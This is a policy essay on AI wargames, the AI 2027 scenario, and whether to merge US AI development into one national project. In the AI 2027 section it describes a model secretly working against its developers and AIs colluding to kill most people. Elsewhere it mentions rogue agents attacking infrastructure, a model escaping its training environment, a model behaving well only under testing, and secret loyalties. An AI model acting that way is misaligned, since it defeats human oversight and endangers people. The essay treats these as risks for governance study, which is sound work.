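In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players in all four runs argued about the culprit. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, so a government that had already mobilised against China would have antagonised the country whose help it needed.

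The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while in another all 11 had government experience. Players in every group wanted better ways to identify the attacker, which is more convincing than if only the analysts had wanted them.

Girven, who works on the programme, wrote that RAND had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios in about a year, and that the goal was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of the newer runs, in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus that had escaped by accident.

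In a European version, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. Criminals in the scenario were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the company therefore meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The officials also had no independent way to test the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding as leverage to get more information. This could help in a crisis, but only if officials had attached the conditions to the funding beforehand.

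In May 2026 the US Army gathered executives from 14 technology companies for an exercise set in 2027, in which an enemy's AI attacked military networks and kept adapting to the defences. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Brandon Pugh, the army secretary's main cyber adviser, as suggesting that the government might accept more risk in a conflict when deciding how closely people should supervise AI. Race models describe the same erosion of caution, but here the pressure comes from an attack already under way.

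### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, had worked at OpenAI. The authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending the story's events. Its leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain.

In AI 2027, China realises in 2026 that it is falling behind, mostly because it lacks chips. It sends all the new chips it can make or smuggle to one huge site, the Centralized Development Zone, which has 10% of the world's AI computing power, about as much as one top American lab.

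In the scenario AI 2027, the White House discusses nationalising the AI company OpenBrain in early 2027, after seeing how well its newest model, Agent-2, can hack. The president's advisers warn that a takeover would ruin a successful company, and he settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. The new terms come too late to stop Chinese spies, who use an insider's administrator access to copy Agent-2 in pieces from many servers in about two hours. The model's weights total 2.5 terabytes, so a strict limit on outgoing data would have made the theft take weeks.

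After the theft, the government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. It also tries to sabotage the Chinese project with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has isolated the site from outside networks. The scenario thus fits the expectation of MAIM's critics that a threat of sabotage would fail against a hardened project. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

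The story splits in the autumn of 2027, when a leak reveals evidence that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, is working against its developers. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind. The AIs on both sides eventually cooperate with each other and kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models. The government uses the Defense Production Act to move the other American labs' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from about 20% to 50%. The United States and China later reach an agreement, and a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

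The slowdown ending is close to Aschenbrenner's hope that a consolidated American project could have room to pause, but the company remains private. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says the authors expected strong pressure for government control once AI mastered cyberwarfare, but not full nationalisation. The executive order that followed Mythos in 2026 was much weaker than the post's comparison with uranium miners suggests.

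### Which parts are estimates

Some parts of the story rest on calculations. The authors published separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, and how fast AI would automate research. Other parts reflect their choices about what people would do.

| Step in the story | What the authors estimated | What they chose | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China pools its chips, 2026 | How many chips it could make or smuggle | That Beijing would put them under one project | Chips still spread across many companies |
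| China steals Agent-2, early 2027 | How well a leading lab could protect its weights | The date, and that the theft would succeed | No confirmed theft of frontier weights |
| Washington tightens control, 2027 | How capable the models would be by then | The president's decisions | Mostly voluntary measures |
| The two endings | How fast AI could improve itself | The committee's vote and how the AIs behave | Not yet testable |

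The estimate of security has been fairly accurate. In the story, OpenBrain is at about SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3, which is close to what the Financial Times reported about the leading labs later that year. The political choice in the first row has matched events less closely so far.

The authors wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and *AI 2027* says they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They did not necessarily consider the two endings equally likely.

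A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. If four steps each had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 13% chance of happening. The scenario is presented as one of many possible futures, but a reader who remembers the theft, the sabotage and the committee may forget how many events had to happen in sequence.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. By their preferred measures, progress was 58 to 66% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Another way of combining the predictions, which they thought was less reliable, gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had risen surprisingly slowly.

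The story reaches superintelligence 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 51 months, until mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and placed the period from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s. These revisions concern the speed of the technology and do not test the authors' views about theft or government control, because the story's main events of that kind come in 2027.

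### Shared assumptions

Wargames and scenarios are not independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it used RAND's security levels to describe OpenBrain's defences. Lifland ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Chessen, who helped to write the report on Two Moonshots, has argued publicly that AGI is not a wonder weapon. None of this is improper, since people who know the subject are bound to know each other, but it means that a Chinese theft of weights can appear in a game because the designers read about it, and then in a scenario because it happened in the game.

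A scenario's design can determine the answer to a question before anyone plays. geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises a RAND report with eight possible AGI futures. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States, while in "Cold War 2", decentralised development helps its rivals. RAND chose the futures partly to illustrate the effects of centralisation, so they are not evidence that centralising would help. Two Moonshots similarly gives players a Chinese crash programme as a premise, so it can show how Americans might react to one but not whether China would start one.

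Designers have several ways to reduce the problem. RAND mixes AI specialists with officials who have little technical background, requires no preparation and repeats each scenario with new people. *AI 2027* asked readers for criticism and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld changed two assumptions in the original story. In his version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and the shutdown of Agent-4 goes less smoothly. Changing only two assumptions is more useful than changing everything, because readers can see how much the original depended on one dominant company and an AI that its developer could switch off.

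In the exercise described in *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, used an AI agent in place of human opponents. Members of two House committees played Washington in a crisis set in 2027, and the agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations, played Beijing. The agent may avoid some American habits of thought. But its training covered only published doctrine and detected operations, so it may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do in secret or in a situation they had never faced.

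A better test of the rivalry argument would vary the intelligence that players receive. Half the groups could get firm proof of a Chinese crash programme, and the other half ambiguous evidence like that which American analysts had about Soviet missiles in 1959. If both halves recommended emergency measures, that would suggest that officials might start a race without good evidence of a rival programme.

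## One national project or several companies

A government that steps in because it fears a rival must still decide who should build the models. It could leave the work to competing companies and impose strict security rules on them, form a partnership with those companies and allied countries, merge American development into one national project, or propose a project that includes its rivals. No country has tried the last three at the frontier of AI, so most claims about them rest on judgement and on analogies with other large programmes.

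### Seven tests for a project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares three of these options in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024). He names seven qualities that a project to build advanced AI should have, and ranks the options from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each.

| Quality | What it requires | Companies | National project | Allied partnership |
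|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | It keeps the models from people who would misuse them | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It deploys nothing without rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids a race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
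| Hard to misuse | Its owner cannot easily turn the AI against other people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could realistically happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the ranks, which Belfield does not do, gives the partnership 10 points and the other two 16 each. These totals are a poor basis for comparison. Two of the qualities, non-adversarial and peaceful, depend on how rivals would react, so one guess about China counts twice. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and a project's other ranks don't matter if it never happens. Belfield acknowledges that AI governance researchers disagree about which kind of project would do best.

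His model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led. Allies paid for different levels of access, and Lockheed Martin was the main contractor. He admits it became notorious for delays and cost overruns. In a pilot for the AI version, the partners would order the next generation of chips, build one cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If that went well, the partnership would grow and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps with an exclusive right to buy the best chips for a time. By then it would be a centralised project with more members, and most objections to centralising would apply to it too.

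Allies would bring things the United States lacks. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, Taiwan's TSMC makes the best chips, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. Belfield also hoped that allies would share the cost, but that argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. He expected a very large training run to need a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and four American companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026 alone.

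Belfield rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. Rivals cooperate at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on the International Space Station, but he says neither has much military use, whereas partners in an AI project could steal a model and use it against each other. A joint project that worked would do the most to ease the race, but starting one would also take the most trust.

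Alongside the partnership, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, which would inspect developers but build no models itself. It could oversee the partnership's work. It would also check that each country regulated its developers properly, and countries that failed could not import advanced chips. The threat would work well on countries that depend on imported chips. China is trying to end its dependence on them, so each year it would have less reason to join.

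### The case for merging

Suppose five American companies are all close to building an AI that can do research on its own. If one stops because its tests look alarming, the other four can carry on, so the country's safety depends on the least cautious company. Each company also has to take the same dangerous steps, such as letting a new model run its own experiments for the first time. A merged project would take each step once, and could stop without falling behind an American competitor.

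*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, takes no position on whether to merge but identifies one advantage of doing so. A single project could adopt one set of rules for when to stop, and no domestic competitor would gain by having looser ones. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with Anthropic's policy at the time she wrote, which let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

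The argument from security is similar, because a thief needs to rob only the least protected company. If five companies had equally good models and each had a 10% chance of losing its model to a spy, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A merged project would be safer from theft if its risk were below 41%. If pooling chips and ending duplicate research also lengthened the American lead, the project would have the extra time that Aschenbrenner hopes to see used for safety work.

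The most careful reply is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough research note. Forethought agrees that merging would reduce racing among Western companies, but suspects that it would help less than people expect. Teams inside one project could still compete, and a government could restrain several companies by regulation. Competition can also make companies safer, because it gives them a reason to look for faults in one another's models, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

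Forethought does not know whether these good effects of competition would outweigh the bad ones. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, even though each company has good reason to look more careful than the other. This is some evidence that competition has not made them careful enough.

Forethought accepts that one project would be harder to steal from if nothing else changed, because it would have fewer systems to protect, more money and closer help from the government. But a rival might attack such a valuable target harder, and start before the defences were ready. The government could also secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. The risk of leaks also grows with the number of staff. If five companies with 1,000 researchers each merged, and a crash programme then hired 10,000 more, three times as many people could leak the project's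 secrets.

Forethought concludes that merging would probably protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to get past better defences and the strongest motive to try. This is plausible, but it assumes that China's motive would grow about as much as the difficulty of stealing the models. The 41% in the example above means that merging would increase the risk of theft only if China became more than four times as likely to succeed against the merged project as against any one company. The engineering evidence supports Forethought on a narrower point. RAND found that developers would need government help to stop the strongest attackers. A government can give that help to several companies without merging them, although vetted staff and secure buildings would cost more for five companies than for one.

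### Whether China would slow down or speed up

Forethought considers the possibility that merging American AI projects would ease the race with China by speeding up American development, since a longer lead leaves more time for caution.

Forethought gives several reasons why it might not happen. China might merge its own companies in response, and might be better at it. The American project might lose time to bureaucracy or have fewer new ideas once its companies stopped competing. China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had told the public it needed the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even if it was far ahead.

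Defenders of merging can answer that China doesn't have the chips to respond. Forethought lists this as one way its own view could be wrong, and later evidence partly supports it. China is still far behind in chips, but its best models were only about seven months behind in early 2026. If a merger gained the United States five months and a Chinese merger gained China five, the gap would still be seven months, and both countries would have programmes whose purpose was to win.

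The Soviet Union responded to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo with its own programmes. Its bomb programme succeeded, but its Moon programme failed. These cases suggest that China would probably respond to a US national project, but they do not show whether it would catch up.

Belfield agrees that a national project would alarm other countries the most, and thinks including allies would help. A president could hardly plan a surprise attack with AI if several governments and companies had to know about it. The partners would also have to exchange information about planned training runs and safety test results, and they could show China an edited version. This would reassure China if it mainly feared a reckless president, but if it feared falling permanently behind the West, a partnership that controlled nearly all the world's advanced chips might alarm it more than an American project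 would.

### How a single project could stop itself

If a government merged the companies, it would need a way to stop when its models became dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse drew up a plan for this by interviewing experts in AI safety and governance and borrowing from the rules of other dangerous industries. Her plan would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run, in roughly these steps.

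1. An engineer sees a sign of danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment, and tells a designated colleague to halt the run. That colleague has had no contact with the model, so it cannot have manipulated them.
2. The engineer sends a report to the audit and risk-monitoring teams within the hour.
3. If they find the threat credible, the report goes to the project's Board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
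4. The Board decides whether to resume. Before it does, the technical teams must present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

A spy or saboteur could misuse the power to halt a run. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

The Board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it binding powers. A supermajority would have to approve each new stage, including the start of a large training run, the first use of a model inside the project and any expansion of the model's access to other systems. Of the precedents Hastings-Woodhouse describes, the closest for the Board's membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, so the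 AI Board would have more power.

Her other proposals include a protected way for staff to dissent anonymously, through a representative. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe but have no part in deciding how to respond. Another would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises such as a stolen model or a threat of war. A separate project, with looser security, would develop ways to verify an international agreement. The Board would also limit how much research the project could hand over to AI. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, that system cut the usual delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

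Several of these measures have worked elsewhere. Airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains, and Toyota lets any worker on a production line stop it. Planes and production lines don't hide their faults, however, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an AI might behave well only because it knew people were testing it. She also accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A president who believed China was close behind would then have a strong reason to replace the Board's members or ask Congress to weaken it.

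### Secrecy and scrutiny

A national project would keep more secrets than companies do. Keeping some of them, such as the model weights and the gaps in a data centre's defences, would protect the public. But Belfield argues that secrecy also helped to cause several Cold War panics, including the missile gap and a Soviet fear of falling behind in biological weapons, because few people could challenge the claims behind them. He suggests strong protection for whistleblowers, oversight by Congress and the courts, and a habit of open argument inside the project.

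Companies already keep secrets, so merging them into one national project would replace commercial secrecy with official secrecy, and the public would lose less than a comparison with open science suggests. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about how far AI has taken over AI research never leaves the companies. OpenAI published detailed information about how it built GPT-3 in 2020, which would be unusual for a frontier model now.

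It would still be a loss, because a government can demand information from a company that it might not demand from itself. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, under which developers would send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the dangers of models they use internally and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In a national project, one part of the government would send these reports to another.

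A classified project could still be scrutinised, though. If it were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it and report to Congress twice a year, and the public could see an unclassified version within 60 days. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors have the expertise and would appoint a special one. How much the public could learn would depend on what the government classified. Fist and colleagues think most leading companies in both countries already know the general technical measures of AI progress, so publishing them would give China little. If they are right, a national project could keep its weights and newest methods secret and still tell the public how capable its models were and what had gone wrong with them.

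### Who could check a government with the only frontier model

Forethought thinks merging the companies into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With no competitor, a single project would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose its mistakes. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And because several companies would have to share access to one president, a single project would be closer to the White House than any of them could be.

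An extreme danger is a coup by a small group that controls the AI. Forethought worries that someone could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it serves a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. Rival companies with similar expertise might find the loyalty, but a single project could leave no outsiders able to look for it. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay against centralised power, likewise argues that having several projects could remove much of the concern.

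A law could create some checks by making the project sell its models through many companies and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought has not seen a plan that seems strong enough, because a government can abandon a policy, while a company that stops selling good products loses its customers to a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features do not address this problem. Her report does not cover concentration of power, and her Board would judge only whether a model was technically safe. The Board could properly approve a model that did exactly what it was told, which a president could then use against his opponents.

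Defenders of a national project can reply that a president is more accountable than a company's chief executive. This is true today, partly because a president needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and some of them refuse illegal ones. An AI that could do their jobs would weaken that protection.

They can also point out that one company may come to dominate the others. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress warned that a company that had automated its research could keep for itself models far better than any available to the public. That might give it great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. The institute calls these risks speculative, but the fear of a coup through a national project is speculative too.

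Forethought doesn't think a monopoly is inevitable. If selling AI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, and competition doesn't push prices down too far, two companies could share the market and both make money. A government could also make the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. If the largest training runs use five times as much computing power each year and better methods make that power almost three times as effective, as Epoch AI's figures and the estimate that RAND cites suggest, this rule would keep rivals within about ten months of the leader. It would also give spies several more places from which to steal a nearly new model.

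The allied countries in Belfield's proposal would be a rather weak check on the United States. He expects the United States to make the final decisions and host the machines, while its partners could complain or leave. If the Netherlands and Taiwan left, the project would lose its supply of new chips but keep its existing chips and models. He also describes a stronger measure, which is to build chips that start a large training run only after every partner has approved it with a cryptographic key. Each partner could then veto new models, but could not use the key to stop the United States from misusing existing ones.

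Forethought tentatively opposes merging, a view that depends on how it weighs the dangers. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put that chance at 50% might accept a much greater concentration of power in exchange for more caution, provided that merging did make developers more cautious.

### The case for public ownership

Ackerman bases much of his case for public ownership on distrust of the people who run AI companies. He argues that outsiders cannot tell whether executives who predict disaster mean it or are advertising how powerful their products are. He also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model over the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. He presents this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because limiting one power of regulators does not make smaller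 harms legal. His complaint that the public can't see inside the companies is better founded, but inspectors could address it without public ownership.

Another argument for nationalisation concerns who deserves the money from AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies built their models from the collective work of humanity, so the public should own them, and that any bailout should come with nationalisation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half the stock of the largest AI companies and hold it in a public fund. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) would go further than Sanders, and adds that executives who predict mass unemployment have little basis for calling partial nationalisation unfair.

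The idea also has support on the right. In *Automatic for the people?*, Reuters columnist Dolan writes that President Trump has said he and Sanders are not far apart on the economics, and that officials have discussed with companies whether they would give up shares voluntarily. Dolan also notes that the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel rose from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year.

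That profit illustrates an objection in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). A government that owns shares in a company gains when the company does, so it has a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. A safety rule that cut Intel's value by a tenth would now cost the government $5 billion. If it owned half of every leading AI company, it would have far more to lose from a pause. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests small, non-voting stakes in companies that receive public help. These would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would also leave the companies' decisions with the people Ackerman distrusts.

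Belfield estimates that buying the companies outright would cost trillions of dollars at market prices. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government turn the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors decide they are worth nothing, which would avoid most of that cost. But the essay also notes that frontier models lose their value within months, so even if the government bought the companies cheaply, it would soon have to spend heavily on training new models.

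Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes these proposals, says that every major technological revolution brings calls for government control or ownership. That pattern is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that every such call was wrong. All these positions rest mainly on views about fairness and power, and none requires a merger, since a government could own half of each of five competing companies.

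### Slowing the companies without merging them

If the main reason to merge companies is that a single project can stop, governments might look for a way to make several companies stop together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress examined their case and proposed a conditional version. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the AI it already had.

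The institute finds empirical support for the employees' claim that AI is taking over more AI research. In one test, Anthropic's models improved the results on an open safety problem by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved them by 23%. But as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress. The institute finds that the employees' claims that automation would be dangerous, and that pacing is the right response, depend more on qualitative argument.

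Because of this uncertainty, the institute recommends only steps that would be useful even if the danger never came. These include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, tougher controls on chip exports, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it is doing. Fist and colleagues, who worked on the report, say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if the government regulates badly.

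Pacing would be much easier to reverse than a merger, and the companies could go on checking one another. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that companies already classify their most capable models as high-risk and restrict who can use them, which brings their rules closer to a government's. Officials could start from those thresholds rather than invent new ones. They would have to act quickly, however, because the research they wanted to slow would speed up other work.

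China is a harder problem for pacing than for a merged project with a long lead, because a country that slows its companies gives its rival time to catch up. The institute proposes tightening chip controls while working with China on shared guidelines and verification. Each measure makes sense separately, but pursuing both would require Beijing to cooperate on restraint with a government that is trying to keep it behind.

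One project and several may also differ less than they seem to. Forethought believes that the difference between good and bad versions of each matters more than the number of projects. In its example of a good single project, the project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In its example of a good system with several projects, a central body would have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model. In both, the government decides when to train much more capable models, and private companies compete to put them to use.
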